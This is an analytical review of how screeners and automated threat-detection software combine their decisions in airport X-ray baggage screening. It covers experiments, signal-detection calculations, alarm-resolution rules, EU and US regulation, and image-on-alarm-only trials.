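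In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) tested an adaptable aid with 30 certified screeners and 31 students, and excluded one student from the analysis for poor detection. Of the rest, half of each group worked without the aid. The other half could switch at any time between no support, a red frame around the whole bag, and a red frame around the suspected object. Participants searched 265 greyscale images for guns and knives, which appeared in half of them. The aid was correct 75% of the time. It raised an alarm for every bag with a threat, but it also produced false alarms and miscues, in equal numbers.

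| | d' | Threats correctly located |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 1.15 | 42% |
| Students with the aid | 1.49 | 57% |
| Screeners alone | 2.29 | 74% |
| Screeners with the aid | 2.33 | 78% |

The students improved significantly on both measures. The screeners' small gains could have been due to chance. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that screeners used the aid to confirm their own judgement, while students let it guide them.

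The aid changed the screeners' threshold. The published averages correspond to a hit rate of roughly 76% without the aid and 84% with it, while the false alarm rate rose from 6% to 9%. These figures imply that screeners reported more threats with the aid, although the paper's discussion describes a shift towards fewer reports. An airport might welcome more hits in exchange for more false alarms, but it could also get more hits by instructing screeners to report threats more readily.

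This experiment cannot show whether the freedom to choose a setting helped, because no group had to use a fixed one. Screeners changed the setting about once in eight images and students about once in three. Three of the 15 screeners with access to the aid left it switched off. Guns and knives were fairly easy for the screeners, who might have gained more from an aid for explosives.

### Explaining why the software fails

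Checkers might treat the software's marks more sensibly if they understood its errors. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues tested this in *Some cues are more equal than others*, where 120 students searched 256 greyscale images for guns and knives. All the students learned that the software could be wrong. Half also read an explanation that it may mistake a harmless object for a threat because the two look similar.

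The explanation did not improve detection or change how much participants trusted the aid, but it slowed them down. They took 1.59 seconds to report a threat with the explanation, compared with 1.37 without it, and with the less reliable aid they took 4.50 seconds over a harmless bag, compared with 3.54. Earlier studies had found that such explanations increase trust, but in most of them participants rated a system without using it.

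The text was short and contained no examples, and Chavaillaz and colleagues recommend testing longer, interactive training with feedback. The text also covered only one kind of error. Knowing why an algorithm mistakes harmless objects for guns gives a checker no particular reason to search the rest of the bag.

The appearance of the wrongly marked object had a much larger effect than the explanation. For some students, the aid's false alarms marked objects shaped like a weapon, such as a gun-like part of a suitcase, while for others they marked objects that looked nothing like one, such as a plastic box. The first group had a d' of 2.14 and the second 2.57, although the aids were equally reliable. Better software may therefore leave checkers with fewer false alarms, but each may be harder to dismiss. Chavaillaz and colleagues did not test miscues, so it is unknown whether a convincing wrong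 mark also makes people more likely to miss a threat elsewhere in the bag.

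## Combining the two judgements, and who may clear an alarm

Each bag gets two judgements, one from the software and one from the screener, and the checkpoint needs a rule for combining them into one decision. Changing the rule can affect the hit rate more than improving the detector would.

### Two simple rules

This example pairs software that flags 75% of threats and 7% of harmless bags, like the detector in the 2025 experiment, with a hypothetical checker who, working alone, would reject 80% of threats and 5% of harmless bags. We assume for now that their errors are independent, so the checker is as likely to find a threat the software missed as one it flagged.

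If a bag goes to secondary search only when both the algorithm and the screener judge it suspicious, the combined hit rate is the product of their hit rates, and the combined false alarm rate is the product of their false alarm rates. If suspicion from either one is enough, a threat gets through only when both miss it, so the combined miss rate is the product of their miss rates.

| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' |
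|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% | 0.07 × 0.05 = 0.35% | 2.95 |
| Either suffices | 1 − 0.25 × 0.20 = 95% | 1 − 0.93 × 0.95 = 11.65% | 2.84 |

Among 1,000 bags of which 20 contain a threat, the stricter rule finds 12 threats and sends about three harmless bags to search. The "either suffices" rule finds 19 threats and sends 114 harmless bags to search. Both rules separate threats from harmless bags better than the software (d' = 2.15) or the checker (d' = 2.49) does alone. The two rules differ mostly in threshold, and "either suffices" is the natural choice for explosives, where a miss does far more harm than a search.

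Automated decision applies that rule, since a flag or a suspicious screener is enough to stop the bag. A second algorithm that can only cancel flags applies the rule that both must agree, as does image on alarm only. On-screen alarm resolution follows neither, because the screener has the last word on every bag. The combined hit rate is then

H(pair) = H × R(flagged) + (1 − H) × R(unflagged)

where H is the software's hit rate and R is the share of threats that the screener rejects, with or without a flag. If the frames had no effect on the screener, both values of R would be 80% and the pair would find 80% of threats, as if the airport had never bought the detector. Under on-screen resolution, the detector is worth only as much as the change it causes in the screener's decisions.

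### When both miss the same threats

The assumption that the software and the checker miss threats independently is optimistic, because overlapping objects and bombs hidden in electronics are hard for both software and screeners, as the experiments on unmarked threats suggest. If the checker finds only 30% of the threats the software misses, the "either suffices" rule detects 75% + 0.30 × 25% = 82.5% of threats, not the 95% expected under independence.

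The same overlap raises the hit rate when both must agree. A checker who still finds 80% of all threats, but only 30% of the unflagged ones, must find almost all the flagged ones, so the joint hit rate rises from 60% to 72.5%. The hit rates under the two rules always add up to the sum of the individual hit rates (here 155%), so overlap raises one by as much as it lowers the other.

An airport that searches every flagged bag might therefore do better with a slightly weaker detector whose misses screeners can catch. If a detector finds 80% of threats and screeners catch 30% of those it misses, the joint hit rate is 86%. With a detector that finds 75% of threats, but whose misses screeners catch 60% of the time, the joint rate is 90%. A buyer can't work out the joint rate from the detector's test results alone, because it depends on which threats the detector misses and how often screeners catch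 them.

### The best possible combination

Both rules discard information, since they treat a flag that barely passed the threshold the same as one with an extreme score. In the ideal combination, the software reports its score, and the decision depends on a weighted sum of that score and the checker's degree of suspicion. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) uses this combination as a benchmark.

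The best weights are proportional to each judge's d'. On the software's scale, the average threat lies d'₁ standard deviations above the average harmless bag, and on the checker's scale it lies d'₂ above. Multiplying each score by its own d' and adding the two puts the centres d'₁² + d'₂² apart. If the errors are independent, the spread of the sum is √(d'₁² + d'₂²), and dividing the distance by the spread gives

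d' = √(d'₁² + d'₂²)

For the invented pair, √(2.15² + 2.49²) = 3.29. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the pair would find 95% of threats. This is as many as under the "either suffices" rule, with less than half the needless searches. The exact weights hardly matter, because equal weights would still give 3.28.

Shared errors matter much more. If the two scores have a correlation of r among both threats and harmless bags, the best achievable value becomes

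d' = √((d'₁² + d'₂² − 2r × d'₁ × d'₂) / (1 − r²))

With r at 0.5, the pair reaches only 2.70, not far above the checker's own 2.49.

Airport software usually shows the screener a frame but no score. The screener can still use the frame well by requiring less evidence to reject a flagged bag and more to reject an unflagged one. Psychologists call this a contingent criterion. If threats and harmless bags are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious, the best adjustment gives the independent pair a d' of about 3.0.

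### How well people combine them

Bartlett and McCarley compared real decisions with seven such models. In three experiments, 113 people recruited at an Australian university judged whether an image made of random dots contained more blue or more orange. For half of the test images, an aid gave its own answer first. The aid was right 93% of the time (d' = 3), and the participants knew this.

The aid raised their d' by 0.54 on average, from roughly 2. But they would have done better still by copying it every time.

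| Strategy | Predicted d' minus observed d' |
|---|---|
| Ideal weighting of the two scores | +1.00 |
| Equal weighting of the two scores | +0.92 |
| Best shift of threshold after each answer from the aid | +0.69 |
| Report a target if either does | +0.46 |
| Leave every decision to the better judge | +0.29 |
| Defer to the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| Settle disagreements by a coin flip | −0.27 |

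Participants shifted their thresholds towards the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have. The threshold measure c moved to −0.54 after one answer and 0.60 after the other, when the ideal values were −1.19 and 1.19. A model in which people defer to the aid on some fixed share of disagreements fitted the data equally well. Bartlett and McCarley think it less plausible, because it works only if that share varies from person to person with no pattern.

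In two of the three experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence, but this did not help participants. This suggests that showing a confidence score beside each frame may not help screeners either, although a colour or a word may be easier to use than a number on an unfamiliar scale.

The dot task is very different from baggage screening because it requires no search. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) repeated the comparison with coloured X-ray images in which participants looked for a knife. The aid was again 93% reliable and gave its diagnosis as text. Performance was worse than with the dots and came closest to the coin flip. It was similar across three experiments that varied, among other things, when the aid's answer appeared and how common knives were.

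Under the coin-flip model, the pair's hit rate and false alarm rate are the averages of the checker's and the software's rates. The invented pair would find 77.5% of threats and reject 6% of harmless bags, which gives a d' of 2.31. That is lower than the checker's own 2.49, so this checker would do better to ignore the software.

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) observed a small loss of this kind. They gave 45 novices five or ten seconds to search greyscale X-ray images for guns and knives. After a brief glimpse of the whole image, participants could see only the part inside a small window that they moved with the mouse. For half the images, a coloured border and a short message showed the verdict of an aid that was right 85% of the time.

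Participants judged 88.3% of images correctly without the aid and 86.3% with it. The published averages imply that their hit rate stayed at about 90%, while their false alarm rate rose from about 13% to 17%. The aid flagged 97% of the images with a weapon and 27% of the harmless ones, so participants copied some of its false alarms and gained almost nothing from its hits. The change in their sensitivity was too small to distinguish from chance, but there was clearer evidence that they lowered their threshold for reporting a weapon.

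Rieger and colleagues attribute the result to the aid being less accurate than the participants. This can't be the whole explanation, because a less accurate aid can still improve a joint decision if it makes different errors. The aid scored 2.59 on the measure d_a, well above the participants who had five seconds (1.96) and a little below those who had ten (2.81). The participants failed to use the information it provided. They also searched less of the harmless images when they had the aid. The experiment is a weak test of how dangerous that habit is, because the aid missed only two weapons per participant, both near the end of a block.

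Better software doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020) found that people used an aid almost ideally when it was barely better than chance, and much less efficiently as it improved. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, reports a similar trend in simulated subway screening. With a plain "Danger" or "Safe" message, the combined d' of screener and software exceeded the software's own by about 70% when the software was right 70% of the time, by 41% at 80% reliability and by 11% at 90%.

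Zhou also tested graded messages, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for doubtful cases. With the most reliable software, participants who saw these messages reached a d' of 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the software alone. This is weak evidence against graded alarms as a remedy for the cry-wolf effect, because each reliability level had only six students. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the software, which makes the human-software pairs look better than they were.

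### On-screen resolution against automated decision

If checkers make poor use of flags, an airport can stop letting them decide about flagged bags. Hättenschwiler and colleagues tested this in two experiments with screeners from two international airports, who differed in work experience and familiarity with automated aids. The experiments compared on-screen resolution, automated decision and screening without a detector.

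With on-screen resolution, experienced screeners already detected complete bombs well, and the detector improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job improved substantially on both. Automated decision gave better detection than either of the other procedures but slightly more false alarms, at a level that Hättenschwiler and colleagues considered acceptable in operation.

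The advantage comes partly from how the comparison is set up. Under automated decision, a correctly flagged bomb counts as found, because no one can clear it before the search. The result therefore depends on how many true alarms screeners would otherwise dismiss, which varies with the threat.

In a 2022 experiment with bombs in electronic devices, a hard case, Huegli and colleagues tested only on-screen resolution. Their figures still allow an estimate of what would have happened if every flagged item had gone to search and the screeners had treated the unflagged ones as before.

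| | Bombs stopped | Harmless items searched |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics in trays, on-screen resolution | 54% | 9% |
| Electronics in trays, automated decision | 85% | 18% |
| Electronics in bags, on-screen resolution | 39% | 4% |
| Electronics in bags, automated decision | 80% | 13% |

In both cases, searching every alarm adds about nine searches per 100 harmless items and stops 31 to 41 more of every 100 bombs. Huegli and colleagues recommend this policy whether or not passengers leave electronics in their bags.

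The estimate assumes that screeners would search unflagged images as carefully as before and that secondary search always finds the bomb. Screeners might search better because they would have no alarms to resolve, or worse if they came to feel that the machine had taken over the job. If secondary search finds 90% of the bombs that reach it, the figures for bags become 72% and 35%, and automated decision keeps its advantage. That advantage would shrink if officers examined each bag less thoroughly because they had more to open.

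The National Research Council's *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999) found that American operators who resolved alarms from explosives detectors sometimes performed much worse than the machine alone. It also explained that clearing an alarm is hard on the operator because a flagged bag is more likely than others to contain explosives, the image may be ambiguous, and passengers are waiting. The council wanted managers to back operators who follow the procedure, and to judge them more on effectiveness than on throughput.

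### The price of searching every alarm

At a lane that handles 200 bags an hour, a false alarm rate of 5% produces 10 false alarms an hour. If each search takes five minutes, that is 50 minutes of work, which one officer could in principle manage. At 7%, the work rises to 70 minutes, more than one officer can do. At 20%, the lane needs more than three officers for false alarms alone, not counting searches prompted by items such as knives or bottles of water.

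In practice, that officer would be a bottleneck. Alarms come in clusters and some searches take much longer than others. In the standard queueing model for one officer, with random arrivals and highly variable search times, the average wait before a search begins is

wait = search time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the hour that the officer is busy. At 50 minutes out of 60, the average bag would wait 25 minutes. With a second officer, the same model gives about one minute. An airport can therefore avoid most of the delay without doubling the staff at every lane if neighbouring lanes share their search officers.

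Whether automated decision is worth the extra cost depends on how rare bombs are. Suppose one bag in 100,000 contains a bomb, and the bags otherwise resemble those in the 2022 experiment. For every million bags, automated decision would stop about four more bombs and require about 93,000 more searches. Each extra bomb stopped would therefore take about 23,000 searches, or 1,900 hours, which is roughly one officer's working year. Few people would call that too expensive for keeping a bomb off an aircraft. If only one bag in 100 million contains a bomb, each extra bomb stopped would take about a thousand working years, and the money might save more lives if spent on another security measure.

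Resolving alarms on screen also takes the screener time, and a growing queue leaves less time for each image. In Rieger and colleagues' experiment, halving the time per image lowered novices' accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, a much larger drop than the aid caused. Most of the loss came from missed weapons, and the aid did not offset it.

For airports that keep on-screen resolution, CASRA recommends training screeners to recognise that some explosives look like harmless organic material, and sending bags to secondary search when the alarm can't be resolved on screen. In 2019 it wrote that, judging from observations at airports, screeners still seemed to confuse the two in CT images, although nobody had yet studied this. A fixed sequence of checks for each alarm may also help. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018), in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, concluded that such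 a protocol has the potential to raise detection with three-dimensional images. The claim is cautious and comes from a conference paper that was not peer reviewed. Screeners could also still dismiss true alarms under a protocol that ends with them clearing the bag.

Using automated decision only for explosives would avoid many of these problems with fewer drawbacks. Screeners could still clear alarms for guns and knives, which they recognise much better, and only bags with alarms that can't be settled from an image would go to the search table. The system would have to mark the two kinds of alarm differently so that screeners know which ones they may clear.

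### A second detector as alarm resolver

The other way to spare the search table is to let a machine clear some of the alarms. With two detectors in series, a bag goes on to the checker or to a search only if the second detector confirms the first one's flag. The hit rate of the series is

H(series) = H₁ × H₂(among threats that detector 1 flagged)

and the false alarm rate follows the same pattern.

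A detector at the upper end of the 2018 ranges flags 90% of threats and 20% of harmless bags. If a second detector has the same rates and makes independent errors, the two in series flag 81% of threats and 4% of harmless bags. Their combined d' is 2.63, compared with 2.12 for one detector, and searching every remaining alarm becomes practical.

Suppose both detectors learned from the same images. Cheese that looked like explosive to one will probably look like explosive to the other, and both will learn the same error from a mistake in the labels. The second detector might then confirm 97% of the true flags but also 80% of the false ones. The two in series would find 87% of threats and flag 16% of harmless bags, with a d' of 2.13. The airport could have achieved almost exactly the same result by raising the first detector's threshold.

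The harm from shared errors depends on how the airport connects the detectors. In series, the second detector checks only what the first has flagged, so it could not have caught the threats the first missed. Shared misses are therefore harmless, but shared false alarms remove the benefit of a second detector. If the detectors work in parallel and either can stop a bag, shared misses remove the benefit, because both machines fail on the same threats. Detectors trained on the same images are likely to share both kinds of error. Different training images help, but two networks that analyse the same scan are still affected by its defects, such as misleading readings from overlapping objects. A trace test or a scan that uses a different physical method is more likely to be independent. A vision-language model that checks another program's flags may also share that program's errors.

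Before relying on a resolver, a buyer would need its separate results for the first detector's true and false alarms. Its hit rate and false alarm rate on an ordinary set of bags can't replace these results, because the bags that trigger alarms are the ones that look like threats to a machine.

A resolver may also change how the screener behaves. In the experiment with 122 screeners, the state-of-the-art detector flagged 86% of bare explosives, but the screeners dismissed about half of those alarms, so they caught only 43% of the explosives. Suppose a resolver cancelled a tenth of the true alarms and most of the false ones. The resolver and screeners together would catch more than 43% if the screeners, seeing fewer false alarms, accepted more than 56% of the remaining true alarms instead of 50%. This is plausible because screeners' compliance rises with PPV. But even at 60% acceptance, they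 would catch only 46% of bare explosives, whereas sending the remaining alarms straight to search would stop 77%.

The National Research Council noted in 1999 that when a second explosives detector resolves the alarms of the first, the human decision at the first machine may not be critical. Responsibility for clearing the alarm then lies with the second machine and whoever set its threshold.

### Who may clear an alarm under present rules

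CASRA wrote in 2019 that some countries use on-screen resolution for explosives alarms and others use automated decision, but it did not name the countries. The manufacturer Smiths Detection describes the same division in *Low false alarm rates reduce touch points* and points out that mandatory searches mean more physical contact between officers and passengers' belongings. The argument is fair, though the company has an interest in making it because it sells detectors with few false alarms.

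In the European Union, screeners may clear APIDS alarms on screen, but they may clear explosives alarms this way only with some detectors installed before July 2023. This division broadly matches the evidence, because screeners judge the shape of a gun far better than the material of a bare explosive.

The US TSA has its own protocol for on-screen alarm resolution. The National Academies mention it in their review of false alarms from explosives detectors.

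The EU's AI Act of 2024 might seem to add a further duty. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias.

Article 14 does not apply directly to airport screening equipment. Article 2(2) excludes high-risk systems from most of the Act if they fall under the older product laws listed in Section B of Annex I, which include Regulation 300/2008 on civil aviation security. However, Article 102 amends that regulation to require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it adopts detailed rules on the approval and use of security equipment that contains AI. Those requirements will therefore affect airports and manufacturers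 only through future aviation rules.

Under Article 14, the overseer should also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output. Automated decision preserves this power but moves it to the search table, where an officer can reverse the alarm after testing or opening the bag. The rules would have to explain this, because Article 14 could be read as favouring on-screen resolution, the procedure that performed worse in the experiments.

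## Showing the checker only flagged images

Under image on alarm only, the screener sees only the images the software flags, so the checkpoint can't stop a larger share of threats than the software detects. If the software flags 80% of threats and the screener recognises 90% of those, the checkpoint stops 72% of all threats.

The ceiling on detection differs by type of threat. An explosives detector alone would not flag most guns and knives, so an airport can hide unflagged images from the checker only if it also runs APIDS software. In AFCEA's *Marrying Algorithms for Travel Safety*, Melissa Conley of the TSA said the agency was working with manufacturers on algorithms for prohibited items to complement the explosives detection on its CT scanners. The European Commission (2023) likewise accepts APIDS for the belongings of airport staff and other non-passengers only in combination with an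 explosives detection system. For an item that neither program was built to find, the ceiling may be little higher than the false alarm rate.

### Fewer images, and more threats among them

Suppose the software has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and one bag in 100,000 contains a threat.

| Per 100,000 bags | Every image shown | Only flagged images shown |
|---|---|---|
| Images to view | 100,000 | about 5,000 |
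| Threats among them, on average | 1 | 0.8 |
| Share of images with a threat | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 6,250 |
| Viewing time at six seconds per image | 167 hours | 8 hours |

Flagged images probably take longer than average, but even at 30 seconds each they would take only 42 hours.

Threats are 16 times as common among the flagged images because a flag multiplies the odds of a threat by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. This factor falls when two programs run on the same images. If an explosives detector and an APIDS each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless bags, independently of each other, the screener would see almost 10% of all images, and threats would be about eight times as common among those images.

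In return, the checkpoint gives up every threat that the software misses and the screener would have caught. Out of 100 threats, this software hides 20. If the screener would have found 30% of those, hiding the images loses six threats, and the screener has to find six more among the 80 flagged ones to make up for it. That means a rise of 7.5 percentage points in the share of flagged threats that the screener recognises. In general,

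required rise = R(unflagged) × (1 − H) / H

where H is the software's hit rate and R(unflagged) is the share of unflagged threats that the screener would have found. With software that flags 95% of threats, the required rise is only 1.6 points. Image on alarm only could therefore improve detection overall, but only if screeners do better when they see fewer images with more threats among them.

### The prevalence effect

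Checkers may miss fewer threats if they see only flagged images, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In the laboratory study that Kunar cites, which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, misses rose from 7% to 30% when targets were rarer. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues reported the same effect in newly trained American airport screeners, who found more threats when half of the simulated bags contained one than when at most 5% did.

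Besides giving up sooner and demanding more evidence, people search less well when targets are rare. In the eye-tracking studies that Donnelly and colleagues review, participants looked at fewer objects in each image, took longer to reach the target, and more often failed to recognise it when they did look at it.

Screeners encounter targets more often than the rarity of bombs suggests. As Donnelly and colleagues point out, screeners also search for other prohibited items, which turn up far more often, and threat image projection adds simulated threats. In one published study of screeners at work, these test images made up 4% of the total.

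### Whether a sixteenfold rise would help

Wolfe's 2005 figures go no lower than one target in a hundred images. Suppose every further tenfold fall in prevalence lowered z(hit rate) by as much as the fall from 10% to 1% did. People would then find about 19% of threats at one in 100,000 and 37% at one in 6,250. Because the software flags only 80% of threats, the checkpoint would stop 30% of them (80% of 37%) if people saw only flagged images, compared with 19% if they saw every image. On this estimate, hiding the unflagged images would be a clear improvement, but the estimate extrapolates a laboratory result across three orders of magnitude.

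It also assumes that screeners respond to a difference in prevalence that they may never notice. If one bag in 100,000 contained a threat, a screener who viewed 1,000 images per shift would see one about every 100 shifts if the airport showed every image, and every six shifts if it showed only flagged ones, which is a large enough difference to notice. Bombs are surely much rarer. If one bag in 100 million contained a bomb, a screener who worked 220 shifts a year would see one about every 450 years when viewing every image and every 28 years when viewing only flagged ones, and so would probably never see one either way.

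The comparison also depends on when the airport adds test images. If it adds them at a rate of 4% to whatever images the screener views, the screener experiences about the same prevalence in both arrangements. If it adds them before the software sorts the images, and the screener sees only flagged ones, their share rises from 4% to 40%. Interpolation between Wolfe's figures suggests that the screener's hit rate would rise from about 79% to 92%. But because the software flags only 80% of threats, the checkpoint would find about 74% of them, fewer than before. Within the measured range of prevalence, the checkpoint would lose slightly more detections to the software's misses than it would gain from the higher prevalence.

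Both estimates leave out the effect of the frames, and they treat flagged images as no harder than others, although they probably are.

An experiment with professional screeners could settle much of this. One group would view every image, with frames on the flagged ones, and another would view only the flagged images. Researchers would have to count any threat the software failed to flag as a miss for the second group, or that group's detection rate would look too high. Low prevalence makes such a test expensive but still possible. With one threat per 1,000 images, 100 screeners who each viewed 5,000 images would see 500 threats in total. At six seconds per image, each screener would need a little over eight hours. The second group should work for the same length of time to keep fatigue comparable. A third group at an even lower prevalence would show whether the effect keeps growing or levels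 off.

### Hidden images in a simulated subway checkpoint

One of Zhou's three conditions was image on alarm only. Zhou calls it "automated decision", a term that at airports means every flagged bag goes to search. Zhou recruited 21 graduate students and analysed the data of 18, but explains only one of the three exclusions. Each participant judged 100 coloured X-ray images in each condition, with nine seconds per image. Guns, knives, scissors or cutters appeared in 30% of the images. The participants were in three groups of six. The software was right 70% of the time for one group, 80% for another and 90% for the third, and each group knew its figure.

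The other two conditions used the plain (binary) and the four-level messages. In the hidden condition, the software dimmed and hid every image that it judged safe, and participants rechecked only the rest. The settings determine what they could see:

| Software's reliability | Images shown, of 100 | Prohibited items shown, of 30 | Harmless images shown, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42 | 21 | 21 |
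| 80% | 38 | 24 | 14 |
| 90% | 34 | 27 | 7 |

Even a perfect participant could therefore find at most 70%, 80% or 90% of the prohibited items. The false alarm rate also could not exceed 30%, 20% or 10%, because participants could not reject a bag they were not shown.

How well participants did with hidden images is unknown. Zhou left this condition out of the performance analysis because participants decided about only some of the images, which makes d' hard to compare. The binary alarm results allow a rough comparison. Zhou's reported gains over the software alone imply that participants who could see every image had a d' of about 1.8, 2.4 and 2.8 at the three reliability levels. If they had no bias towards answering "threat" or "harmless", they found about 81%, 88% and 92% of the prohibited items. At each level, this is more than they could have found in the hidden condition. At 90% reliability,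 the two-point difference is too small to mean much, and it would disappear if participants were at all reluctant to report a threat. The paper doesn't give separate hit and false alarm rates, which would show whether they were.

At 90% reliability, binary alarms produced a significantly higher d' than the four messages (p = .003), but the difference was not significant at 70% or 80%. The abstract on Zhou's conference page also reports a significant overall effect of alarm type, but the full paper reports no significant effect (p = .351). Response times did not differ significantly either. Zhou did not measure workload, and the whole session lasted about 45 minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about fatigue.

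Participants rated their trust in each kind of alarm. At 70% reliability, they trusted the hidden condition least, and in interviews they called it unacceptable because they wanted to check the "safe" images themselves. At 90%, they rated it highest on all five scales. Only one of the 15 comparisons was statistically significant, which could easily happen by chance. Trust is also a poor guide here, because people who never see the hidden images cannot notice what the software missed. Zhou nevertheless recommends binary alarms or hidden images for reliable software, and writes that the hidden condition outperformed the human operator at 90%. The paper reports no performance data for that condition.

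### Trials at American airports

The United States has tested the idea at working checkpoints, but the available accounts contain no results. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) funded an earlier algorithm for non-explosive items, which was studied at the Las Vegas airport, then called McCarran. According to Airport Improvement, the algorithm was meant to complement officers' existing procedures and might later reduce their involvement and the number of secondary searches.

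A DHS laboratory selected SeeTrue's software for evaluation in May 2023. SeeTrue (2024) announced in October of that year that, after laboratory tests, the laboratory and the TSA had demonstrated the software at the same Las Vegas airport, now Harry Reid International. The announcement says that the software finds prohibited items in CT images, but does not mention hiding any images from officers.

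TSA official Andrew Craig has since confirmed the plan. In Nevada Public Radio's *Harry Reid International Airport is considered an "Innovation Hub" where new technology* (2026), he described "Image on Alert Only" as a next step and said officers soon wouldn't "have to look at every single image". The article links the plan to new body scanners as well as to bags. On 16 June 2026, SeeTrue announced that the TSA and the DHS laboratory had demonstrated its image-on-alarm-only system at Nashville, in what the company called a field operational assessment.

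Neither of SeeTrue's two announcements gives a hit rate, a false alarm rate, a waiting time or even the number of bags. Craig's remarks, made five months before the Nashville announcement, confirm that the TSA wants the system but not that it works. SeeTrue's July announcement of the TSA's certification said that the software shows its results on the scanner's display and is installed in several lanes of TSA PreCheck, the programme for passengers vetted in advance. That announcement does not mention hidden images either, so it isn't evidence that the TSA has approved image on alarm only for regular use.

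The National Safe Skies Alliance, a non-profit organisation funded by the Federal Aviation Administration, independently evaluated SeeTrue's X-ray software at Seattle–Tacoma airport and issued a report in March 2025. SeeTrue (2025) says the report provides evidence of the software's detection capability, but only qualified airport personnel can obtain the report.

Body scanners are a useful precedent because their software marks suspicious places on a generic outline, so officers no longer inspect an image of the passenger's body. In a report completed in December 2013, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the TSA did not collect or analyse available information that could have made these scanners more effective. If the TSA also failed to collect or analyse such information for bags, it could use image on alarm only for years without learning how well it worked.

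### European approvals

Europe has made more formal progress toward alarm-only viewing, which is meant to let operators skip routine image review. Smiths Detection says in a brochure that an EU standard combining APIDS with explosives detection enables airports to make this change. Bielby (2026) reported in April that the company's own APIDS had been approved for this workflow on one of its CT scanners, after national approvals in the Netherlands and Germany.

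Some airports may already show the checker only flagged images. In January, SeeTrue (2026) quoted its chief executive as saying that airports using its software for image on alarm only had "seen immediate gains in throughput and operational efficiency". He did not name any airports, give figures or say anything about detection.

The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) reports that vendors' claims about APIDS have been difficult to verify independently.

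A test that is adequate for software that marks images may not be adequate for software that hides the images it doesn't flag, because screeners can't catch threats in images they never see. Approval for this alarm-only use is therefore a much stronger claim than approval for marking, and the public needs the hit rate to judge it.

### Staff, speed and remote review

The strongest argument for the practice is that it saves labour. An airport with 20 lanes, each handling 200 bags an hour, produces 4,000 images an hour. Viewing them all at six seconds each takes 6.7 hours of work, so the airport needs at least seven screeners at their displays. If the software has a false alarm rate of 5%, it sends them only 200 images an hour, which one screener in a remote room could view in 50 minutes at 15 seconds each. In practice the airport would need two or three people to cover breaks and busy periods.

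The airport could also use some of the time saved to improve inspection. If it kept a quarter of its original viewing hours, screeners would have 30 seconds for each flagged image instead of six. They could also work shorter sessions, which should help because CASRA found that detection falls with time on task. Airports may not use the time this way, since vendors advertise the software as a way to handle more passengers without more staff.

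How much time this saves depends on what holds up the queue. If a lane produces 200 images an hour and each takes six seconds to review, the screener is busy for only 20 minutes of that hour, so hiding most of the images would hardly speed up the line. At 15 seconds per image, the screener is busy for 50 minutes, and removing the harmless images could shorten the line noticeably. If passengers mostly wait for trays or secondary search, the line will stay as long as before.

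### Lost practice and new threats

Screeners who see only flagged images lose practice with ordinary bags. Donnelly and colleagues describe the ability to clear a bag quickly and accurately from a first impression of the image as one mark of a good screener. This skill probably depends on seeing many harmless bags, but the experiments on image-on-alarm-only screening have not tested this.

The loss would matter most when the software fails. An airport that had switched completely to image on alarm only would then have 20 times as many images to view and too few screeners, who would have had little recent practice. It would have to close lanes, bring in staff from elsewhere, or accept very hurried inspections.

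New threats are a more serious problem. The EU Global Threats programme warns that algorithms and the standards for testing them must keep up with changes in trafficked weapons, and that training images of rare items are slow and expensive to obtain. A screener who sees every bag may stop an unfamiliar object because it looks odd, and developers can then use the image to improve the software. If the software hides that image, the screener can't catch the threat and developers don't get the example.

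Software errors are also less varied than human ones. Two screeners may disagree about the same bag, so one may catch what the other would miss, but the same software with the same settings has the same weakness at every lane. If a person also checks every image, they may discover that weakness.

### Which images to hide

The threshold for hiding an image need not be the threshold for drawing a frame. Zhou's four messages illustrate this, although Zhou did not test the idea. Suppose the software hid only the images that it confidently called "Safe" and showed the doubtful "Possible safe" ones as well:

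| Software's reliability | Ceiling if it hides every image judged safe | Images shown, of 100 | Ceiling if it hides only the confident cases | Images shown, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 42 | 93% | 77 |
| 80% | 80% | 38 | 93% | 58 |
| 90% | 90% | 34 | 97% | 43 |

With the best software, showing the checker nine more images per 100 would recover two of the three hidden items. With the weakest, it would take 35 more images to recover seven of the nine hidden items, which would eliminate most of the labour saving.

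Showing the screener a random share of the unflagged images is another safeguard, but it recovers few threats. For the software with 80% hits and 5% false alarms, lowering the threshold until it flags 95% of threats would raise the false alarm rate to about 20%, if the scores for threats and for harmless bags follow normal distributions of equal width. The screener would then view about 20,000 images per 100,000 bags instead of 5,000. If the airport instead picked those 15,000 extra images at random from the unflagged ones, the maximum share of threats the screener could catch would rise only from 80% to about 83%.

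A random sample also keeps screeners familiar with ordinary bags, and it includes images in which the software detected nothing suspicious at all, where a new kind of threat might be. It can also reveal errors on common items. If one bag in 100 contained a forgotten pocket knife and the software missed a fifth of them, a 1% sample from 100,000 bags would include about two of the missed knives. If threats occurred in one bag in 100,000 and the software missed the same fraction, sampling at the same rate would include about one missed threat for every 50 million bags screened.

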